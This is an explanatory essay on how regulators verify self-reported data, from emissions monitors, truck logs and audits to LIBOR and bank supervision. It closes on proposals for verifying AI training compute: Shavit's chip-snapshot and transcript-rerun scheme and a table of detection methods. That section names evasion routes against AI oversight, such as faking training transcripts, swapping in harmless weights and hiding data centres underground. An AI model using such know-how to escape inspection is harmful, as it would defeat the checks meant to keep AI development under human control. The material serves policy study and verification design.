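A local agency that runs its own monitor can also create a gap in the data by switching it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021, *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*) tested whether American monitors tended to stop when bad air was expected. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with suspicious gaps in 14 metropolitan areas. Most areas had no such cluster, but the finding supports the Acid Rain Program's practice of replacing missing hours with high estimates.

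### Checking with a second instrument

Continuous monitors measure emissions between samples, but a plant can still falsify the readings. In July 2014 China lowered the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal plants from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in heavily polluted, densely populated "key regions". Plants already had to publish hourly readings from monitors in their stacks.

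In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) collected readings from 256 plants in four provinces. They compared the readings from 35 of these plants with satellite measurements of the air within 35 km. A satellite cannot separate plants that are close together, so they chose only plants that each accounted for at least half the coal-power capacity in the surrounding area. They measured changes on a logarithmic scale, which somewhat overstates large percentage falls.

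Outside the key regions, the plants' monitors showed a fall of about 33% and the satellite a fall of about 21%. Some difference is expected because the satellite also detects sulphur dioxide from other sources. For the most isolated plants alone, both figures were about 27%.

In the key regions, the plants reported a fall of 51%. The satellite showed none, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 19% unlikely. Based on how the two measurements were related elsewhere, the satellite should have shown a fall of about 33%. This is good evidence that something was wrong with the reported figures, although it comes from few plants, which supplied only 190 of the 901 monthly observations.

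False data are one possible explanation. Penalties for falsifying readings had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. Plants in the key regions also reported much better compliance after gaps in their data, which lasted 19 days on average. But Karplus and colleagues point out that a plant could have shifted production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor, in which case every published reading might be true. Even by their own monitors, only about half of the plants in the key regions met the new limit in June 2016.

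The Volkswagen fraud also depended on accurate readings. American regulators tested new cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog.

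The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars in ordinary use. In 2013 the researchers put a portable analyser in the back of each car, connected it to the exhaust and drove. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so diesel technology could not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

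The road test did not reveal the software, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. It recalled cars in December 2014 and said it had fixed them. California's regulator tested them again in 2015 and found they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception that September, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

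Volkswagen's rigged cars were clean during the laboratory test, so a better analyser there would not have caught the company. Since 2017 the European Union has also required new car models to pass an emissions test on the road. Road tests are less precise than laboratory tests because traffic, weather and the driver vary, but they are harder for a car's software to detect.

Satellites and portable analysers were useful in these cases mainly because the operator didn't control them. But only 16% of the Chinese plants in the study stood far enough apart to be checked by satellite, and a handful of cars cannot represent every model on sale. A second measurement of this kind is most useful for deciding where to investigate. Regulators still need the power to inspect the plant or demand an explanation, as California did.

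### Truck drivers' hours and crashes

An accurate record of what an operator does may not prevent the harm that led to the rule. The United States has limited truck drivers' working hours since 1937, because tired drivers crash. Drivers recorded their hours on paper. According to *'Data Driven' Review*, for most of the time since 1937, drivers, employers and customers evaded the limits when complying would have made them less money.

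In 2012 Congress required most long-distance truckers to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves. The requirement began in December 2017 and took full effect two years later. The limits on driving hours did not change. The Department of Transportation expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019) reports that the worst violations of the hours rules fell by about 36% soon after the requirement began, and by more than 50% once the government enforced it strictly. The true improvement may be larger, since inspectors could more easily miss violations in falsified paper logs. The device detects driving automatically, but it cannot detect whether time in a parked truck was work or rest, so the driver still has to enter that.

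Crashes did not fall as the government had expected. In *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) apply the criminological idea of offence displacement, that people who can no longer get away with breaking one rule break another instead. They used data from four million roadside inspections, according to the University of Arkansas's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. They concluded that the monitoring devices may have contributed to an overall increase in crashes, because many drivers sped or drove aggressively to cover more miles in their permitted hours.

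Most long-distance drivers are paid by the mile, so a limit on their hours gives them a reason to drive faster. Suppose a driver used to drive 12 hours at an average of 55 miles an hour, covering 660 miles, and write down 11 hours. That driver now has to stop at 11 hours and must average 60 miles an hour to earn the same money. An hour's delay at a warehouse adds to the pressure, because the law also limits the length of the working day, including time spent waiting.

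The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on compliance. A small rise in crashes could have other causes, because freight traffic, weather and the mix of drivers change from year to year, and Congress did not choose at random which trucks would carry the devices. Still, violations of the hours rules fell a lot without a drop in crashes, which is a good reason to doubt that a more accurate log alone will make trucks safer. Paying drivers for waiting time might do more, because it would give them less reason to speed.

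## Finance since 2001: audited controls, transaction data and trading records

A truck's logging device mainly has to record when the truck moves, whereas a large company's accounts summarise millions of transactions, and many entries, such as the current value of a ten-year contract, depend on judgement. Investors can't check these figures themselves, so American law has required listed companies to hire outside auditors since the 1930s. Failures since 2001 have shown that auditors, markets and bank supervisors still relied heavily on information they hadn't verified.

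### Enron and the audit of internal controls

Enron, a Houston energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had set up partnerships that bought poor assets from Enron and promised to cover losses on its investments. Enron's own shares backed many of those promises, so the promises lost their value when the share price fell. Until then, the partnerships kept debts and losses out of Enron's accounts. Enron's ethics code barred Fastow from running businesses that traded with the company, but the board waived it for him.

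Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the company's accounts. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Audit firms reviewed each other at the time, and no public body regularly inspected them. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy.

In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom disclosed another huge accounting fraud, and in July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify the accounts, and it bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also covers how companies produce their figures. As Radical Compliance's *A Question on SOX Compliance Costs* explains, section 404(a) requires listed companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting, and section 404(b) requires large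 ones to have those controls independently audited.

A control is a step that prevents or catches an error. A company might forbid the person who approves an invoice from also sending the payment. An auditor follows one payment through the system to see how the control works, then tests a sample. A sample of 25 payments has a 93% chance of including at least one failure if the control fails in 10% of cases, but only a 22% chance if it fails in 1%. The company must disclose any serious flaw in its controls, known as a material weakness, even if the accounts turn out to be right. Controls like these work well against mistakes and fraud by junior staff, but much less well when a company's leaders agree to waive them, as Enron's board did.

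The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Its inspectors read the working papers of selected audits, visiting firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. In 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, and 39% in 2024, they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These figures probably overstate the problem across all audits, because the PCAOB selects many audits for their risk. An auditor with too little evidence may also have reached the right opinion. Even so, the rates are high for a system more than 20 years old.

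An audit firm can gain a lot by knowing in advance which files inspectors will ask for. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of planned inspections from current and former PCAOB employees, and reviewed some of the audits again before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

The best available measure of whether accounts have improved is the number of restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Restatements by American companies peaked in 2006, partly because the new audits turned up old errors, and fell by well over half in the following decade. Some of that fall occurred because there were fewer listed companies. In 2013 GAO found that companies exempt from the audit of controls restated their accounts more often than those subject to it. Exempt companies are smaller and often have weaker accounting departments,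 so the exemption may explain only part of the difference.

The evidence on cost is clearer. According to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, GAO found in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth over $1 billion. At those rates, a company with revenue of $50 million would pay $570,000, and one with revenue of $5 billion would pay $6.5 million. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) also reports that larger companies pay more but smaller ones bear a heavier burden. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told Congress that regulation also has important indirect costs, which may not depend on a company's size.

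In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from the audit of controls. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, then studied companies with between $75 million and $250 million. They found no specific evidence that the savings from a wider exemption would justify the loss of protection for investors, as Claims Journal (2011) reported.

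In May 2026 the SEC nevertheless proposed raising the threshold to $2 billion. This would exempt about 81% of reporting companies, which account for only about 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Accounting firms oppose the change, but they could lose more than $400 million in fees (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*). Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that Congress meant lighter rules for new companies to be temporary, whereas the proposal would make them the permanent default for most companies.

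Given the 6.5% figure, investors may lose little protection from the exemption for small companies. But the proposal would also exempt every company, whatever its size, for its first five years of public reporting. A company that listed at a value of $100 billion could go that long without an outside audit of its controls.

### Wirecard's bank balances

In 2018 the German payments company Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Much of its reported profit came from partner firms that supposedly processed payments for it, mainly in Asia. Wirecard said these earnings were in accounts run by a trustee, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. By 2020 the supposed balance was €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets.

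Cash in a bank should be one of the easiest items to audit, because the auditor can write to the bank and have it confirm the balance directly. But for about three years EY, Wirecard's auditor, did not ask the Singapore bank for this confirmation, according to the Financial Times. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. EY approved Wirecard's accounts for every year through 2018.

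In early 2019 the Financial Times published allegations of accounting fraud in Wirecard's Asian business. In response, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, banned new bets against the shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint that named two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard later hired KPMG for a special audit, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify the existence of cash that Wirecard had reported. In June the two Philippine banks said to hold the cash told EY, Wirecard's auditor, that the documents for the accounts were forgeries and that Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard disclosed the missing cash on 18 June and filed for insolvency a week later.

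EY's evidence was weak because Wirecard and its trustee had handled it. A bank statement that the audited company has handled is a self-report, even if it carries the bank's logo. A reply directly from the bank is much better evidence, but someone at the bank may be part of the fraud. One of the Philippine banks suspended a junior manager whose signature appeared on a forged document. An auditor therefore has to choose whom to ask, preferably at the bank's head office, without taking the name from the client.

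A 2021 German law let BaFin investigate companies' accounts directly, where previously a private panel had examined them first. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

### From LIBOR to SOFR

For decades, the interest on many loans and other financial contracts depended on the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, which was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other. By 2012 it set payments on contracts with a face value of roughly $300 trillion.

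Every working morning, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow, whether or not it had actually borrowed anything. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. For example, if eight banks submitted 2.95%, 2.98%, 3.00%, 3.01%, 3.02%, 3.03%, 3.05% and 3.10%, the administrator would drop the two lowest and the two highest and average the other four to get 3.015%.

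Suppose the bank with the 3.00% estimate submits 2.90% instead. The administrator discards this figure, but the 2.98% estimate moves into the middle group and the average falls to 3.010%. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, a difference of 0.005 percentage points is worth $125,000. Discarding the extremes therefore limits how far one dishonest bank can move the average, but does not prevent it from doing so.

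Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them slightly, and some coordinated this with traders at other banks. During the financial crisis, banks also submitted low estimates to avoid looking short of money. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to British and American authorities, and payments by all banks eventually totalled about $9 billion.

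It is hard to prove that an estimate is dishonest. In 2015 a London jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former trader, of conspiring to manipulate LIBOR. The UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction in July 2025. It ruled that the trial judge was wrong to tell the jury that a submission influenced by trading interests could not be a genuine estimate, because that was a question for the jury to decide.

Stricter supervision of the estimates could not have solved the underlying problem, because there were too few loans to compare them with. According to Federal Reserve officials, large banks took out only about $500 million of the relevant three-month dollar loans on a typical day.

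The main American replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, or SOFR, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published since April 2018. The New York Fed computes it from actual overnight loans in which the borrower hands over US government bonds as security. It removes some of the lowest-rate loans, because lenders sometimes accept a low rate to obtain a particular bond. It then ranks the remaining loans by rate and finds the volume-weighted median, the rate at which the running total reaches half of the money lent.

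Suppose the day's loans are $10 billion at 4.28%, $30 billion at 4.30%, $40 billion at 4.31%, $15 billion at 4.33% and $5 billion at 4.40%. The loans add up to $100 billion. Counting up from the lowest rate, the running total passes half of that, $50 billion, among the loans at 4.31%, so the day's rate is 4.31%.

To push the rate up to 4.33%, a manipulator would need to add more than $60 billion of loans at 4.33% or higher. Overpaying by 0.02 percentage points on that sum would cost only about $33,000 for one night, too little to deter anyone. But the manipulator would also need $60 billion in government bonds as collateral and lenders for the full amount, and every loan would leave a record. In the real market, the loans behind SOFR came to about $1 trillion a day by 2021, some 2,000 times the volume behind three-month dollar LIBOR.

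Banks stopped submitting dollar estimates for LIBOR in June 2023. SOFR is much harder to manipulate, but it measures something slightly different, the rate on loans secured by government bonds. These loans carry little risk, so SOFR does not necessarily rise, as LIBOR did, when banks lose confidence in each other. A bank whose own borrowing costs rise in a crisis may therefore earn no more on the loans it has made. SOFR can also jump when cash runs short in the market for these secured loans. On 17 September 2019 it reached 5.25%, up from 2.43% the day before. Most borrowers hardly notice such a jump because their contracts use an average over a longer period, and one day at that level adds only about 0.03 percentage points to a 90-day average.

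### The Flash Crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indexes plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. At one point the Dow Jones was about 9% down on the day, and some well-known shares briefly traded for a cent. Global Relay's *CAT might not have nine lives* credits this "flash crash" with prompting the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in American shares and options.

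The SEC and the futures regulator took almost five months to publish their reconstruction of the crash. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains why such work was slow. Regulators could request records from brokers through a system called electronic blue sheets, but these covered only completed trades. Separate audit trails each covered part of the market, and combining them was laborious and error-prone. Records of completed trades are not enough to detect spoofing, in which a trader places large orders to move the price and cancels them before anyone can accept them.

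In 2012 the SEC told the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator, to build a single audit trail. They reported that it was fully in place in July 2024, 14 years after the 2010 flash crash.

To see how the CAT follows an order, suppose an investor asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to broker B, which passes them to another exchange. Each firm reports every step with its own identifier for the order, and both the sender and the receiver report each transfer. The CAT's software matches the identifiers one link at a time and gives the whole chain a single number. If broker A reports sending 400 shares and broker B reports receiving none, the link fails and the firms must correct their reports.

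Firms must report each day's activity to the CAT by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Regulators can see the raw data a day later, and the corrected, linked data by 8 a.m. on the sixth day. Brady (2025) reports in *Declawing The CAT* that regulators used to receive provisional links on the evening after the trades, but have had to request them since late 2025. These delays mean the CAT cannot stop a crash in progress, though it can speed up an investigation.

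Reconstructing events at several firms also requires their clocks to agree. Brokers must generally keep theirs within 50 milliseconds of official US time. Suppose broker A's clock runs 40 milliseconds fast and broker B's runs 40 milliseconds slow, both within the rule. If broker A cancels an order 50 milliseconds before broker B trades, the records will show the cancellation 30 milliseconds after the trade. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the cancellation could not have influenced the trade. Linked reports help when one firm sent an order to the other, because it must have been sent before it arrived, but they do not help with separate orders.

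The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If they had all occurred in normal trading hours, there would have been about 2.6 million in an average tenth of a second.

The SEC had expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, at an annual cost of $55.8 million. The exchanges and FINRA first budgeted $248 million for 2025. Higher volume explains the overrun, since that budget is about $1.60 per million events at the 2024 volume, less than the $3.80 implied by the SEC's forecast. Much of the growth came from options quotes. The SEC found that the median daily number of these quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

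The SEC has since let the CAT's operators process less data and keep it for less time, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. In March, the SEC (2026) announced that the operators may delete all data older than three years. Three years may be too short for complicated cases. In April 2015, almost five years after the flash crash, American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing that had contributed to it. He later pleaded guilty. The official reconstruction had not mentioned him. The CAT would not have revealed his orders either, because it does not cover the share-index futures he traded.

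The original plan also required brokers to report customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* describes the CAT as one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in finance. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) argues that Congress never authorised it. The SEC dropped the most sensitive items in 2020. In January 2026 it ended all collection of customers' personal details and allowed the operators to delete what they held.

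Regulators can still use the CAT to follow one customer across several brokers, but the customer appears under a coded identifier, and regulators have to ask the broker for the name. This slows investigations somewhat, but a hacker who broke into the database would now learn much less about individual investors. The trade-off seems good, since regulators need names only for the few customers whose trading looks suspicious.

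The dispute over who should pay went to court. Under a plan that the SEC approved in 2023, exchanges could pass their share of the cost on to brokers, who would also pay their own. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued. In July 2025 a federal appeals court found the plan "arbitrary and capricious". Brokers could have been liable for the whole bill of more than $250 million a year, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities Wins Case on SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025). The court also objected to exchanges keeping control of a system that others paid for, as National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025) explains. The ruling left the CAT in operation.

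In March 2026 the SEC approved a revised plan that splits the cost equally among three groups: the exchanges and FINRA, brokers for buyers, and brokers for sellers. Under the 2026 budget, each group would pay about $52 million. The plan prohibits new fees that pass the exchanges' share directly to brokers, and it stops charging brokers after March 2028. The same challengers sued again within days. In its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), SIFMA, another trade group, supported their request to suspend the plan.

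On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. The SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, however, and they would probably pass the cost on to brokers and investors. According to Katten's *Letting the CAT in*, firms would report largely the same information as before. The change would end an awkward arrangement in which 29 exchanges and other self-regulators own the system. FINRA had complained that four groups of exchanges under common ownership held 21 of the 27 votes at the time. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after its official publication.

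It is harder to say how much the CAT has improved market regulation. *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026) reports that the exchanges told the SEC in June that there was "no realistic fallback". That is partly because FINRA shut down its older audit trail in 2021, so the remark is better evidence of the difficulty of going back than of how much manipulation the CAT has caught. In its April release the SEC was still asking which regulatory tasks required the CAT and whether other sources would do.

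### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year, for example, is worth about 20% less once new bonds pay 4%. The bank could have waited for its bonds to mature if depositors had left their money there, but most deposits were above the insured limit. On 8 March it announced a loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day.

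The bank's published accounts had shown the fall in the value of its bonds, and its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had been examining it for years. In a review published seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first. It also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix those they did find.

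The Federal Reserve uses the term "continuous monitoring" for part of its bank supervision, in a looser sense than when it is applied to chimney emissions. Supervisors meet a bank's managers and read its internal reports every week, month or quarter. They also examine the bank separately, rate it once a year, and issue findings on what it needs to fix.

Until 2021, the bank was supervised as part of a group of regional banks that received lighter oversight. In its last ratings in that group, in May 2021, supervisors judged the bank satisfactory overall and its liquidity (its ability to pay depositors on demand) strong. That autumn, a new team for large banks examined its liquidity and issued six findings on areas such as stress tests and emergency funding plans. All six were still open when the bank failed.

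The team also considered rating the bank's governance deficient that autumn. The team and senior colleagues decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade, because the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. In May 2022 examiners found serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit, and the downgrade followed in August.

Under the Federal Reserve's rules, a deficient rating normally leads to an enforcement action. Supervisors planned a memorandum of understanding, an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing specific problems. Several offices had to review the text, and some officials wanted to see whether further examinations would add to it. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed almost seven months later.

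By then supervisors had described much of the danger themselves. In November 2022 they told the bank about a problem with how it modelled interest-rate risk. On 1 December the supervisory team sent senior officials a memo on how the bank might cope with a recession. Customers had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and the team warned that the bank would suffer large losses if it had to sell bonds to meet further withdrawals.

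The review gives several reasons for the delay, including pressure that staff said they had felt since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. No formal policy required this, and the review acknowledges that the effect of the pressure is hard to judge. In at least one case, though, staff told the bank in 2021 that an agreement on its computer systems was coming, then dropped the agreement because they did not expect policymakers to pursue it.

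Supervisory resources also fell behind the growth of banks. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of American banks grew by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. Supervisors spent fewer hours on Silicon Valley Bank from 2017 to 2019, although it was growing fast. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed closer scrutiny of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. When the bank crossed the new threshold, the Federal Reserve had not yet formed the team that was to supervise it.

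Critics disagree about what to fix. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues that examiners had drifted into something like management consulting and lost sight of basic financial risks. The review's findings give this some support. Of the 31 still open when the bank failed, about 13 concerned computer systems, data or information security, six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest-rate risk. In August 2022, supervisors still rated the bank's exposure to market movements satisfactory. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also found that supervisors had failed to scrutinise how rising rates affected the bank's investments, according to ABA Banking Journal.

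American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* rejects the review's criticism of the 2018 regulatory changes and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases. Higher rates caused the losses, but they affected every American bank and only a few failed. They also don't explain why six findings on liquidity stayed open for 16 months.

Since 1991, American law has required supervisors to restrict any bank whose capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, falls below fixed levels. Silicon Valley Bank never triggered this rule, because it could legally exclude the fall in its bonds' value from the calculation. At the end of 2022 it had about $16 billion of capital and $15 billion of uncounted losses on bonds it meant to hold to maturity. A limit based on market values would have forced supervisors to act while they were still collecting evidence. Advocates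 of bank-style supervision for AI companies would need to find an equivalent limit.

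## AI from 2020 to 2024: computing power becomes the quantity to check

Supervisors can at least look up a bank's capital, but in 2020 they had no comparable number for AI companies. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that many of these companies had published ethics principles, but outsiders could not easily tell whether they followed them. It noted that airline passengers trust an aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions behind it, regardless of the manufacturer's publicity.

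Their report listed ten mechanisms that could give outsiders evidence. Four involved institutions: outside audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to misuse or break a system), payments to people who find flaws, and shared reports of incidents. Three involved software: audit trails, ways to interpret models, and ways to train on private data without exposing it. Three involved hardware: secure chips, precise measurement of compute, and computing power for academics to test companies' claims.

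An audit trail for AI would log the steps in a system's design, training and operation. Brundage and colleagues compared it to a flight data recorder. Industries such as nuclear power already had standards for the records that safety-critical software must keep, but AI had no such standards.

Developers had no standard way to report compute either. Chips do arithmetic at different levels of precision, so two operations are not always equivalent, and many projects build on previously trained models. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed that a company try to account for one project's compute in detail, rather than call for a general reporting requirement. An auditor could use such figures much as nuclear inspectors use a material balance. A company with 10,000 chips has 3.65 million chip-days a year. If its declared projects used 2.5 million, the auditor can ask the company to account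 for the other 1.15 million. There may be an innocent explanation, since chips also sit idle or run models for customers.

OpenAI, where some of the report's main contributors worked, said it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms. But the industry became less open about compute. In 2020, AI researchers commonly published how much they had used. By February 2024, leading companies were increasingly keeping it secret, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

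### Why compute

Sastry and colleagues argued that governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm for almost nothing, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects with known speeds, so inspectors can count them, and whoever holds the chips can cut off a user's access.

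Few companies make AI chips. At the time, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactured most of the world's most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, could build.

AI performance also depended increasingly on compute. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010 to 2023, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and using more chips, which made the largest projects harder to hide.

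Compute, like the carbon monoxide in the chimney, is still a proxy for what people care about. Sastry and colleagues considered it a good rough guide to the risk from the most capable general-purpose models. They also warned that a satellite image of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are doing. Most AI computing goes into running finished models, and many data centres do other work. Because closer monitoring could reveal private information or trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever controls it, Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

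### How many chips a training run needs

A language model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making a prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, and multiplying these two numbers by six gives about 3.15 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP).

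A run of 10^26 FLOP, over 300 times larger, would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, running for 90 days. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. Assuming it achieves 40% of that in practice, one chip does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. An eight-chip H100 system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster would draw about 41 megawatts before cooling. A developer could instead use 8,000 chips for a year, but that is still a large industrial installation.

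### Shavit's design for catching a forbidden run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model, was the most detailed early plan for checking such runs. It assumes that a government or international body has banned some kinds of large training run and that a chip owner may try to carry one out secretly.

In the plan's first step, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the work at random moments, perhaps once every ten days, and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. The owner keeps the copy, while the chip keeps only a hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the copy. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew it could swap in harmless weights beforehand.

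An inspector could learn little from the weights alone, so the owner must also keep a transcript of every training run. The transcript contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. To test it, the inspector picks some checkpoints, repeats the training from each to the next, and checks whether the result nearly matches the next recorded checkpoint. It will not match exactly because the hardware introduces small random differences.

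Partial reruns save a lot of computing. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the owner has faked 5% of them. Rerunning 45 segments at random gives a 90% chance of picking at least one fake and uses 4.5% of the original compute. To protect trade secrets, the reruns would take place on a disconnected cluster that both sides trust, and the inspector would see only whether the transcript passed and whether the run obeyed the rules.

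Inspectors also need to know which chips exist. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make the necessary chips, so governments could record each chip in a directory as it left the factory and track it to its owner. Inspectors would then pick chips at random from the directory, check their serial numbers, read their logs and look for signs of tampering. An owner who did not want inspectors in the building could send the chips to a neutral site.

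The sampling formula for readings and containers also applies to chips. If 1% of an owner's chips were used in a forbidden run, inspectors would have to check about 230 chips for a 90% chance of finding one that was used in the run. If each chip recorded a snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% of the chips in the run would record no snapshot in a given month, so inspectors would have to check about 240. The 32,000 chips above would be 1% of a stock of 3.2 million. In a stock of 10 million, the same run would require about 720 checks, before allowing for missing snapshots.

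Smaller training runs take many more checks to detect. Shavit calculated that if the world had 10 million H100s, inspectors would need about 6,000 checks a year to detect runs of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within a month, but 2.4 million for runs the size of GPT-3. For runs of 10^25 FLOP and chips three times as fast, he estimated 232,000 checks. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

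The estimate covers only inspectors and assumes that the rest of the system works, but Shavit acknowledged several problems. Nobody had a proven way to detect a faked transcript, and other researchers had already defeated an earlier version of the rerun test. Firmware could not reliably distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling, so owners would have to be allowed to exempt some chips. Companies had also sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy it and run it on ordinary hardware without this system detecting it.

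### Lessons from arms control

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether states would accept inspections like these. He thought the main obstacles could be made no worse than those nuclear negotiators had overcome, if engineers first developed affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. States had already disclosed the locations of their nuclear plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union had even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of chip inspections would be no higher than that of nuclear safeguards.

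He also recommended starting with a limited system that governments could expand quickly. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the arms talks of the early 1970s, so each side relied on satellites and other intelligence. Inspections came later, first for intermediate-range missiles and then for long-range ones. The IAEA gained its wider powers only after it missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

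Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, but this is weak evidence because each had faced at most a few known attempts to cheat. A system that detects only 37% of cheating would still have a 5% chance of catching three cheats out of three. The record also leaves out undiscovered cheating and the loss of access, which has since become the bigger problem. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, in February 2023, and Iran has shut inspectors out of almost all its nuclear sites.

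*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the more basic objection that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts can check against objective standards, whereas there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. This objection applies much less to chips than to a model's behaviour, which is why these proposals measure compute.

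*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a secret data centre or training run and gives an example of how a state might evade each.

| Method | What it requires | What it could reveal | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial sensing | No permission | Heat and cooling equipment | Build underground |
| Whistleblowers | No permission | Secret sites or projects | Keep the team small |
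| Energy monitoring | No permission | Unexplained power use | Build inside a power plant |
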